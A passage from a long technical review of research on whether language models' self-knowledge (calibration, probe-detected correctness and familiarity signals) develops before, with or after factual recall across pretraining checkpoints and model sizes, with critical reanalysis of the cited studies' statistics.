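| 500 | 45.3% | 0 | 0.95 |

ECE is zero throughout. AUC jumps as soon as the model has learned a few people and then has little room to rise, while accuracy is still low. A real model's confidence would take many intermediate values, so the jump would probably be less abrupt. But the example gives one reason why a correctness signal might seem to "saturate" early, as Tamoyan and colleagues concluded from their probes. Recall could be uneven, with the first facts learned already standing out from the rest, even if self-knowledge doesn't develop ahead of recall.

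### Confidence in OLMo 3 as its knowledge changes

Wang and colleagues provide more recent evidence from checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 3 and Marin 8B. They tested recall on TriviaQA and on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they grouped answers with the same meaning and used the probability of the largest group as the model's confidence.

Between 10% and 100% of the main stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.6% on TriviaQA and from 64.8% to 78.6% on *Jeopardy!*. Its expected calibration error, averaged over four checkpoints from 40% of training onwards, was 0.069 on TriviaQA and below 0.03 on *Jeopardy!*. Confidence was therefore fairly well calibrated while recall was still improving. The averages don't show whether calibration was improving too.

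The study's main contribution is to follow individual questions. A confidence score can have a high AUC just because some questions are easy at every checkpoint. To test for this, Wang and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B's confidence in its TriviaQA answers at an early checkpoint to predict which questions later checkpoints would get right. The AUC was 0.832, not far below the 0.884 obtained from the later checkpoints' own confidence. Most of the apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from stable differences between questions.

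The next comparison used only questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. For OLMo 3 7B at 40% and 100% of training, TriviaQA had 753 such questions. The later checkpoint was correct on 527 and the earlier one on 226. A score that reflected only question difficulty would be the same at both checkpoints, so it could not be used to identify the right answer.

The models' own confidence did better than that. Across the three models and two datasets, it was higher for the correct answer in roughly 63% to 68% of cases, after the researchers gave equal weight to the questions a model had gained and those it had lost. This is direct evidence that confidence and recall change together to some extent on the same facts. It doesn't show which changed first, because the comparison uses only the two checkpoints at which the answers differ.

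Part of this result may also reflect knowledge the model already had. When the researchers used an earlier checkpoint to score the later checkpoints' answers, its probabilities also tended to favour the correct answer. On *Jeopardy!*, the earlier Marin 8B checkpoint's probabilities did so more reliably than the later checkpoints' own confidence.

A further experiment allows a rough comparison of accuracy and AUC at two points in training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on that makes the model rate its confidence in a proposed answer from 0 to 9. For OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA, add-ons trained and tested on the same checkpoint gave these results:

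| Share of pretraining completed | Recall accuracy | AUC of rated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.9% | 0.860 |
| 100% | 65.6% | 0.885 |

The AUC was already close to its final value at the first checkpoint, while accuracy later rose by almost 14 points. But that checkpoint came after 590 billion tokens, about twice as many as in Pythia's entire pretraining run. The add-on also receives the proposed answer as input, so it could be checking the answer against stored facts instead of predicting whether recall will succeed. The AUCs come from a single fine-tuning run.

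The add-on trained at 10% of pretraining still had an AUC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, but the one trained on the final checkpoint had an AUC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that later checkpoints contain additional features that an add-on can use, while the earlier features mostly persist. If so, the information behind a model's confidence kept changing long after the AUC had nearly levelled off.

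## Do models hold or check facts that they cannot yet state?

A model that cannot name the director of *Inception* might still answer "true" to the statement that Christopher Nolan directed it. Or its activations might favour "Nolan" while its output favours another name. In either case, recall accuracy would miss some of the model's knowledge of the fact.

This matters for timing because a probe could seem to detect self-knowledge before the model can recall the facts, when it is only detecting stored facts that the test question failed to bring out. If a model can recognise "Nolan" but not produce it, a good correctness signal should predict that the model will answer incorrectly.

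### The same fact in six formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one question format can also use it in others. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, with 46 each about capitals, official languages, landmark locations, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

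Of the 105 checkpoints, 100 come from the main stage of pretraining. They are about 14,000 steps apart, or roughly 60 billion tokens, which is a fifth of Pythia's entire training run. The other five come from midtraining, a stage of training on long texts, and the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions.

A fact "emerges" in a format at the first checkpoint where the model gives the correct answer a high enough probability. If p is the probability of the answer's first token and c is the probability expected from guessing, the adjusted score is

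(p − c) / (1 − c)

and its average over the ten wordings must exceed 0.6. For an open question, c is 0, so the model has to give the correct token an average probability above 60%. For a true-or-false question, c is 0.5, so the average has to exceed 80%. The format itself emerges at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of the facts pass this test:

| Format | Example | Probability needed | Step at which the format emerges |
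|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 60% | 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap to fill | 60% | 70,000 |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 60% | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | The question with four cities to choose from | 70% | 99,000 |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 80% | 868,000 |
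| Verification | Is it true or false that the capital is Paris? | 80% | Long-text stage |

If all the formats drew on one shared store of facts, a fact should be available in a format as soon as that format works and the fact has emerged somewhere else. Elhelo and colleagues write this as

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the step at which fact f emerges in format t, E(f, other formats) is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and E(t) is the step at which format t emerges. For example, if the capital of France emerges in open questions at step 85,000, it should emerge in multiple choice by step 99,000.

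The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it failed in 50.3% of 1,074 combinations. The researchers left out combinations where the fact had not emerged in another format first. They also did not count a failure if, by the expected step, the model could no longer handle the format or no longer recalled the fact in any other format. They did not apply this second rule to successes, so it favoured the prediction.

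Changing the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model. For the larger model, the failure rate was 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8, although the stricter cut-off left only about two thirds as many combinations to test.

These failures don't prove that the model stores each fact separately for each format. A fact that appears just one checkpoint late counts as a failure. The format itself can also cause failures. In completion, for example, a model can continue "The capital city of France is" with "one of" instead of "Paris", which may be why facts appeared on time least often in that format (31.9%). The rate was highest in multiple choice (72.3%).

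Elhelo and colleagues also compared the log probabilities without a cut-off. If each fact and each format had its own level of difficulty, the sum of the two should predict the log probability. It did not at any checkpoint, and in the final model the pairing of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation. However, probabilities have a ceiling of 100%, which can produce the same pattern. A famous fact may be near the ceiling in every format while an obscure one drops sharply in the harder formats, even if the model stores each fact only once.

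Better evidence for separate storage comes from experiments on finished models. Researchers trained a mask to find a small set of neurons and attention heads that the model needed for one fact in one format, but not for other combinations of fact and format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set for facts about official languages reduced accuracy on the targeted combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. A single shared store would not allow this, because damaging it should affect the fact in every format. The experiment doesn't show whether the separation already existed early in pretraining.

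### Does stating a fact come before checking it?

Elhelo and colleagues compared recall with checking by measuring, for each pair of formats, how often a fact that had emerged in one also emerged in the other by the expected step. Facts that emerged in open questions, or in either of the two other formats that require the model to produce an answer, carried over to verification in 76% to 94% of cases. The highest rate at which facts carried over from open questions to any format was 84%. Facts that emerged in formats where the model only picks or judges an answer carried over to open questions, and to the other formats besides verification, in 3% to 42% of cases.

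At face value, models can usually check the facts they can state, but they often can't state a fact they can recognise. This is plausible because a model can pick Paris from a list of four cities by ruling out the other three.

However, much of the difference between open questions and verification may come from when the two formats emerged. A fact that emerged in open questions at step 100,000 had well over a million more steps to emerge in verification before it counted as late. A fact that emerged in verification at the long-text stage had to emerge in open questions at the same checkpoint. The comparison from verification to open questions also excludes facts that had already emerged in open questions, which were probably the easiest to recall. Multiple choice emerged only 14,000 steps after open questions, so timing has less effect on its low rates.

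OLMo 3 could therefore answer many open questions more than a million steps before it could reliably judge statements as true or false. But its activations seem to have carried some information about truth much earlier. Wu and Wei's probe could already separate true from false statements about other facts fairly well after 10,000 steps. In Pythia-6.9B, a truth signal and recall rose over the same steps. The ability to turn this information into a "true" or "false" answer developed late.

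Davidson and colleagues found the opposite order when they taught new facts to finished models. They fine-tuned eight models, from four families, on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures "Blue Striped Axzazari disease". After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the models to name the answer and to judge whether proposed answers were correct. All eight could judge proposed answers before they could name the correct one. The training loss did not reveal this gap, because it fell smoothly while the gap opened and closed.

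The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues' models could already answer yes-or-no questions and lacked only the new facts, whereas OLMo 3 learned many of its facts while it still couldn't handle that format. The fine-tuning result suggests that recognising a fact takes less exposure than producing it. This could also be true in pretraining, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it hasn't been tested directly at that scale.

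A model may also need very little knowledge to answer "yes" correctly. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a fact a new answer, the models started producing the new answer but kept confirming the old one. Both answers had occurred with the subject in training, which seems to be why the models accepted either. A truth signal based on such associations could appear before a model can recall the fact, but it would not separate true statements from familiar ones.

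Guessing is also much easier when verifying an answer than when stating one. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It stated the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Its checking accuracy therefore averaged 84%, while guessing would give 50%. Adjusting for chance as Elhelo and colleagues do lowers the 84% to 68%, which reduces the advantage over stating the score from 34 percentage points to 18.

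### Correct answers that a model never writes

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that finished models hold but do not express. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the sample did not include the correct answer from their database, they added it.

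They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The score can come from the model's output, such as its probability of writing the answer or of responding "True" when asked to check it. It can also come from a linear probe on the activations after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

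One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and the probability of "True" ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though Gemma 2 wrote "Volvo Buses" in none of its 1,000 samples.

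On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In every comparison, K was higher when the score came from asking the model to check an answer than when it came from the probability of writing that answer, so some knowledge that a model fails to produce when answering is still available when it checks an answer.

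In 7.2% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples and had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. In some of these cases, the probe may have responded to an answer's source rather than its correctness, because the correct answer came from a database and the incorrect ones came from the model.

These results come from finished models, so they don't show when the gap formed. The probe also takes a proposed answer as input, so it detects something closer to a truth signal than a correctness signal. It may classify "Volvo Buses" as correct without predicting, before the model answers, that the model will write "BMW".

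A model that cannot answer one question about a fact may still supply the fact when prompted differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it, in most attempts, after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. To pass the strict recall test, a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of which reversed its direction. For example, a model that had learned where Oasis played its first show also had to name the band that played its first show there. In multiple choice, the reversed questions were generally no harder than the others.

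The gap between encoding and recall was wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. For the most visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Recall accuracy at a pretraining checkpoint may also understate what the model has stored, especially for rare facts. A probe could then seem to predict later recall when it is only responding to facts the model has already stored.

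*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning before answering also brings out simple facts that are otherwise effectively out of reach. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because reasoning reaches a fact by several routes, including some that a direct answer doesn't use. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components for a fact about a landmark in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly.

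### Decoding the right answer when the model is wrong

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by Ravulapalli and Chadha, tracks the gap between what can be decoded from Pythia-1.4B's activations and what the model outputs over pretraining. The test uses facts given in the prompt, not stored ones. Each prompt contains new pairings of six nouns with six tasks, followed by some distracting tokens, and the model must then name the task paired with one of the nouns.

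A probe might succeed by detecting which tasks are on the list, without connecting any of them to the right noun. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) checked this in 16 public models by using lists of eight pairs and changing only the noun in the question. A probe that detected only the list would be right one time in eight, or 12.5%. The probes averaged 37 percentage points above that, so they must have detected information about the particular noun.

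In Pythia-1.4B, the probe found the right answer in a growing share of the trials that the model got wrong:

| Training step | Model's accuracy (400 trials) | Errors | Errors where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 272 | 225 (83%) |

At step 1,000, the model was about as accurate as picking one of the six tasks at random. By the end of training, its accuracy had risen by less than 15 points, while the share of errors with a decodable answer had risen by 60 points.

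Ravulapalli and Chadha then tested whether the decoded answer could correct the model's output. For errors in a related set of trials, they added to the activations a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's. This corrected 174 of 271 errors at step 143,000, compared with 21 for a random vector of the same length. At step 8,000 it corrected only 56 of 298, although a vector pointing towards the true answer corrected 239. The two vectors are the same whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of those 298 errors. Changing the activations could therefore already correct most errors at step 8,000, but the probe usually picked the wrong answer.

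This does not mean that the information became decodable before the output began to improve. In a separate version of the experiment that used the same layer throughout, the estimated lag between the two was about 15% in training steps, with a margin of error that included zero. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so it is unknown when it first rose above chance.

A probe may also succeed early in training without the model having learned much, since the probes of Rubin and colleagues did better than chance even on untrained networks.

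*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which covers eight small tasks, including arithmetic and sorting, reports a clearer case of activations being ahead of output. At some checkpoints, probes could extract the correct output token from the models' activations before the models could produce it. These tasks don't test factual recall either, and a probe may have learned part of the task itself.

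### Was the right answer missing from the output?

When a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations but the model gives a wrong one, the model hasn't necessarily lost the information between its activations and its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a simple counterexample.

Suppose the correct answer is A half the time and B half the time, and the model's final activations encode which one is correct. The model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. A always scores higher, so the model always answers A and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activations would correctly choose B on every one of those errors. But the scores also contain everything the probe finds, since B's score is −1 only when B is correct.

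The information lost between the activations and the scores is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

where Z is the correct answer, R is the final activations, S is the set of output scores and H is the remaining uncertainty about Z. In the example, both terms on the right are zero, so nothing is lost. If we know only that the model answered A, one full bit of uncertainty remains. Comparing a probe with the model's top answer measures that difference, which says nothing about whether the scores lack information.

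A fair comparison of activations and output scores needs a decoder for each, tested on the same trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained such a pair at steps 1,000 and 143,000 and tested them on prompts with new wording. On the 193 trials that the model got wrong at step 143,000, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. Their losses differed by only 0.007 (interval −0.179 to 0.162). At step 1,000, the score decoder had a clearly lower loss, though both decoders were right less than 5% of the time.

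The comparison therefore found no sign that the activations contain more information than the output scores. But both decoders did poorly, far below the 83% in the earlier experiment, so the test could have missed a real difference. They had only 20 training examples for each possible answer, were tested on new wording, and used information only from the end of the network. Probes on earlier layers did better than probes on the last layer, and the difference reached about 32 percentage points by the end of training. Some information may become harder to decode as it passes through the network, before it reaches the output scores.

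The scores also moved towards the right answer during training, even on trials the model got wrong. The correct task had the second-highest score in 5% of the errors at step 1,000 and in 22% at step 143,000. Recall accuracy would not reflect this progress because it counts only the top answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real case much like the counterexample. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%.

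In the 4-billion-parameter version, the AUCs were 0.989 and 0.979, so the probe had almost no advantage. The smallest model had the same bias towards "yes" before instruction tuning, so the bias can arise in pretraining. These were logic problems, but a similar bias could help explain why verification emerged so late in OLMo 3. A model that answers "true" to everything scores zero after correcting for chance, even if it gives "true" a slightly higher probability for every true statement than for any false one. Computing an AUC from those probabilities at each checkpoint would show whether they separated true from false statements before the model's answers did.

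A constant bias cannot explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score would not change the answers' order. However, their comparison was uneven because they trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions but used the output-based scores without training. Part of the 40% difference could come from the probe's training, and a decoder trained on the output scores might narrow it.

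## Do larger models gain self-knowledge in step with recall?

Larger models recall more facts than smaller models trained on the same text. Some forms of self-knowledge also improve with size, but not at the same rate. In Pythia, the correctness signal is about as strong at 1.4 billion parameters as at 12 billion. In the Polish Bielik models, entity familiarity is near its maximum at a size where the model still gets most facts wrong.

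These comparisons need only finished models, so they are much more common than studies of checkpoints. They also show how much the apparent link between self-knowledge and recall depends on the choice of measure.

### Judging answers and predicting success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison of four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens.

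To obtain P(True), researchers first had a model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. The method needs no extra training, but without worked examples in the prompt the probability usually stayed near 50%. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration. Models judged short answers better when they saw five of their own attempts before judging one of them.

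Larger models were generally better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, even though their answers were harder to judge. When models judged each other's answers, those from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge.

Kadavath and colleagues also compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it gave a P(True) above 50%. The difference grew with size, which they took to mean that self-evaluation improves faster than the ability to answer. However, the difference can grow even if self-evaluation stays the same. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 5% of its answers are right, 17% of the accepted ones will be right, which is 12 points higher. If 30% of its answers are right, 63% of the accepted ones will be right, which is 33 points higher. The AUC of P(True)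 doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right, and it also rose with size, so some of the improvement was probably real.

P(True) is closer to a truth signal than a correctness signal, because the model can compare the finished answer with what it has stored. The model predicts P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded how many were right. They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned all of it to predict its success rate from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds.

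On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864 for the 52-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, two 12-billion-parameter models scored 0.863 and 0.872. The comparison is rough because the two smaller models had different pretraining data, but it shows no sign that the larger model, at about four times the size, predicted its success on trivia better.

Model size made more difference when the researchers trained P(IK) on trivia and tested it on other tasks. AUC generally rose with size, but even for the largest model it ranged from 0.928 on arithmetic to 0.606 on filling in a missing word in a story.

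Because fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters, P(IK) measures how well a model can learn to predict its own success. It does not show how much of that information was already in the activations at the end of pretraining, which a linear probe tests. A larger model might do better simply because it learns the new task better.

Comparing the two 12-billion-parameter models also tested whether P(IK) measures more than question difficulty. Model A correctly answered 650 questions that model B missed, and B correctly answered 826 that A missed. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own knowledge, but each model's average differed by only about 6 percentage points between the two sets.

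Each model could also learn to predict the other's success. B predicted A's results as well as A did, with an AUC of 0.863 for both. A did slightly worse than B at predicting B's results (0.846 compared with 0.872). P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly difficulty that the two models share.

Still, P(IK) does change with the information available to the model. The 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate rose to 78%.

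### Does the correctness signal grow in Pythia?

Tamoyan and colleagues trained linear probes on four sizes of finished Pythia models, using the same loose definition of "known" as in their study of checkpoints. The results on held-out facts point in different directions:

| Model | Facts "known" | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Gain in points | Baseline errors removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
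| 70M | 17.8% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.551 |
| 1.4B | 19.7% | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 | 14% | 0.842 |
| 6.9B | 25.4% | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 | 32% | 0.857 |
| 12B | 32.6% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 37% | 0.846 |

The gain over the baseline increases with each step up in model size. Tamoyan and colleagues interpret this as larger models developing more robust representations of self-knowledge. But the AUC hardly changes above 1.4 billion parameters, and the probe's accuracy is lowest for the largest model.

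This is mostly because the baseline falls as larger models know more facts, just as it can during training. A perfect probe could gain at most 19.7 points over the baseline at 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 32.6 points at 12 billion.

Dividing the gain by this maximum gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes. This share also rises with model size, but it does not fully correct for the changing baseline because it still depends on how many facts are known. When four out of five facts are forgotten, even a probe that ranks them well will predict "forgotten" for almost everything and so remove few errors.

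We can estimate how much of the trend this explains. Suppose the probe's scores for known and forgotten facts form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.85 in every model. With the best cut-off, the probe would gain 4.4 points over the baseline at 1.4 billion parameters, 7.4 at 6.9 billion and 12.0 at 12 billion, removing 23%, 29% and 37% of the baseline's errors.

So most of the rise in both measures would occur even if the probe ranked facts equally well in all three models. The actual gain at 1.4 billion parameters was smaller than this estimate, so some of the improvement may be real. But the AUCs of the three larger models differ by at most 0.015, while their reported standard deviations are between 0.043 and 0.056.

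The same effect occurs in the opposite direction for Gemma 2. The probe improves on the baseline by less in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one (26.5 points compared with 31.1), although its AUC is slightly higher (0.903 compared with 0.896). The larger model's known and forgotten facts are less evenly balanced, so its baseline is harder to beat.

The only large change in AUC is between the 70-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, where it rises from 0.551 to 0.842 while the share of known facts rises by only two points. This could mean that a correctness signal forms with hardly any improvement in recall, or that the loose definition of a known fact hides the improvement, because the smaller model may count as knowing many facts just by ranking common answers highly.

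The smallest model's probe may also have had too little training. Its AUC on its training facts was only 0.546, whereas a fully fitted probe with 512 weights and about 10,000 facts should reach roughly 0.66 even if the activations were random noise. Tamoyan and colleagues trained each probe for three passes through the data, so longer training might have uncovered a signal in the smallest model. This makes their conclusion that self-knowledge requires a minimum model size uncertain, especially since they tested none of the Pythia models between these two sizes.

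### Probes and output confidence disagree

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested some of the missing sizes with a stricter definition of recall. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one after minor clean-up.

They trained probes on the activations before the answer and at four later positions within it. They also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, adjusted for length. These are the results for Pythia:

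| Model | Recall accuracy | Probe AUC before the answer | Best probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| 410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |

The AUC of output confidence rises along with accuracy, though much more slowly above 410 million parameters. The probe's AUC peaks at 1.4 billion parameters and then falls. Whether self-knowledge keeps up with recall in these models therefore depends on whether one measures it from their confidence or their activations.

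Qwen2.5-7B answered 64.1% of the questions correctly, far more than Pythia-6.9B, but its confidence AUC was slightly lower (0.752) and its best probe AUC only slightly higher (0.671). Its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, which can change a model's confidence.

Confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did in every model from 410 million parameters upwards. Roy and colleagues give the difference for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157 in their abstract, but the AUCs in their results table differ by only 0.101. The comparison gives confidence an advantage, because confidence is calculated from the whole answer while the probe uses a single position. Roy and colleagues argue that confidence cannot be measured before the answer begins, but the model's probabilities for the first token are already available then.

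The drop in the probe's AUC from 0.726 to 0.660 at 6.9 billion parameters is weak evidence of a real decline. With about 500 questions, the margin of error is roughly 0.05 in either direction, nearly as large as the drop. The researchers also used different software to extract the activations of the two largest models. Tamoyan and colleagues found no such drop between the same two Pythia sizes, although they used different facts and labels.

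The accuracies in the table seem to include 52 easier questions that Roy and colleagues had meant to report separately. On TriviaQA alone, Pythia's accuracy rose from 9% to 39%. If the probes also used the combined questions, some of their success could come from telling easier questions apart from harder ones.

The researchers then tried to correct wrong answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations, but this never worked in any of the seven models. The signal could still be real, because changing a signal about whether a model knows a fact will not supply the fact if the model has not stored it.

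### How a model recognises a name

A model might recognise a name long before it can recall much about it. Ferrando and colleagues studied this kind of familiarity in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that approximate an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength, and b is a constant vector. For any token, almost all the strengths are zero. The few active directions, which researchers call features, often correspond to something a person can describe.

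Ferrando and colleagues searched the last token of each name for features that activate on names known to the model or on unknown names. They scored each known-name feature by the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do, and reversed the subtraction for unknown-name features. The best features distinguished known from unknown names across basketball players, films, cities and songs. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

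Changing these features also changed the model's behavior. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller model made it refuse to answer almost every question about unfamiliar entities, and could even make it refuse to answer about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

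The dictionary came from the base model, so the familiarity signal must have formed before developers trained the chat model to refuse questions. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal that later training can use.

Familiarity also appears to influence recall directly. The attention heads that carry attributes from a name to the answer attend less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces their attention to familiar names too. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to names increases during the plateau before recall, so familiarity and the recall circuit might develop together. Ferrando and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

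They looked separately for a correctness signal in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. One feature, usually active on text about unknown or undisclosed information, separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.732. Because this was a different feature in a different model, the strong familiarity results are not evidence of equally strong knowledge about individual answers.

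### Familiar names and unreliable answers

The difference between familiarity and correctness is especially large in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), which studies four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. All four models are instruction-tuned, and the 7-billion-parameter model is a compressed version of a larger one.

Brzezinka collected 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The prompts asked who or what each name was and requested a one-sentence answer. Linear probes then tried to separate famous from invented names using the activations at the end of the prompt. For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had another language model check them. An athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed:

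| Model | Probe AUC, famous or invented | Famous athletes correct, strict rule | Famous athletes correct, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The lenient rule allowed harmless omissions and cut-off answers, but not significant invented achievements. Such inventions were common in the smaller models, which might identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won. Even the lenient rule is a stricter test than naming a single attribute, so the smallest model may recall more individual facts than its score of zero suggests.

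The probe was not just detecting odd-looking invented names. It did equally well (0.998 to 1.000) at separating famous athletes from obscure real ones. A simpler measure, which has no weights to fit, gave similar results. It calculates how widely activity is spread across the neurons in one layer:

effective number of active neurons = 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the result is 1. If 100 neurons are equally active, it is 100. The better of this measure and a related one, based on entropy, had AUCs of 0.946 to 0.984 for famous and invented athletes. Brzezinka chose the best layer and measure for each model, which can make even random labels look predictable, but shuffled labels rarely gave an AUC above about 0.71.

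Familiarity is therefore very easy to detect in a model that is still highly unreliable. It may keep improving beyond 1.5 billion parameters despite the flat AUC, because the probe already ranks almost every famous name above every invented one and its score has little room to rise. Testing moderately well-known names might reveal a difference between sizes.

Brzezinka gave the same Polish names to two Gemma 4 models and found that a probe detected familiarity better in the larger one. Its AUC, averaged over the four categories, was 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the 12-billion-parameter one. The probe detected familiarity with cities and writers more easily than with athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland. So familiarity can still grow with model size when the names are less well known.

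Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. At 11 billion parameters, one probe had an AUC of 0.929, but there were only 9 incorrect cases. At 1.5 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.584 under one definition of correctness and 0.824 under another. With so few athletes and a free choice of layer, chance could account for much of this variation, so the study gives no reliable estimate of how the correctness signal changes with model size.

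The Bielik models also rarely used the familiarity signal when answering. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but the larger Gemma 4 model still refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma 4 model did so for none. A model's activations can therefore differ greatly without the difference showing in its answers, and training after pretraining probably affects whether the model uses that information.

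### Models from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a correctness signal in larger models. They trained each model's probe on trivia and compared it with a predictor that had only the question's text:

| Model | Probe AUC, trivia | Text-only AUC, trivia | Probe AUC, cities | Probe AUC, Olympic medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.586 |
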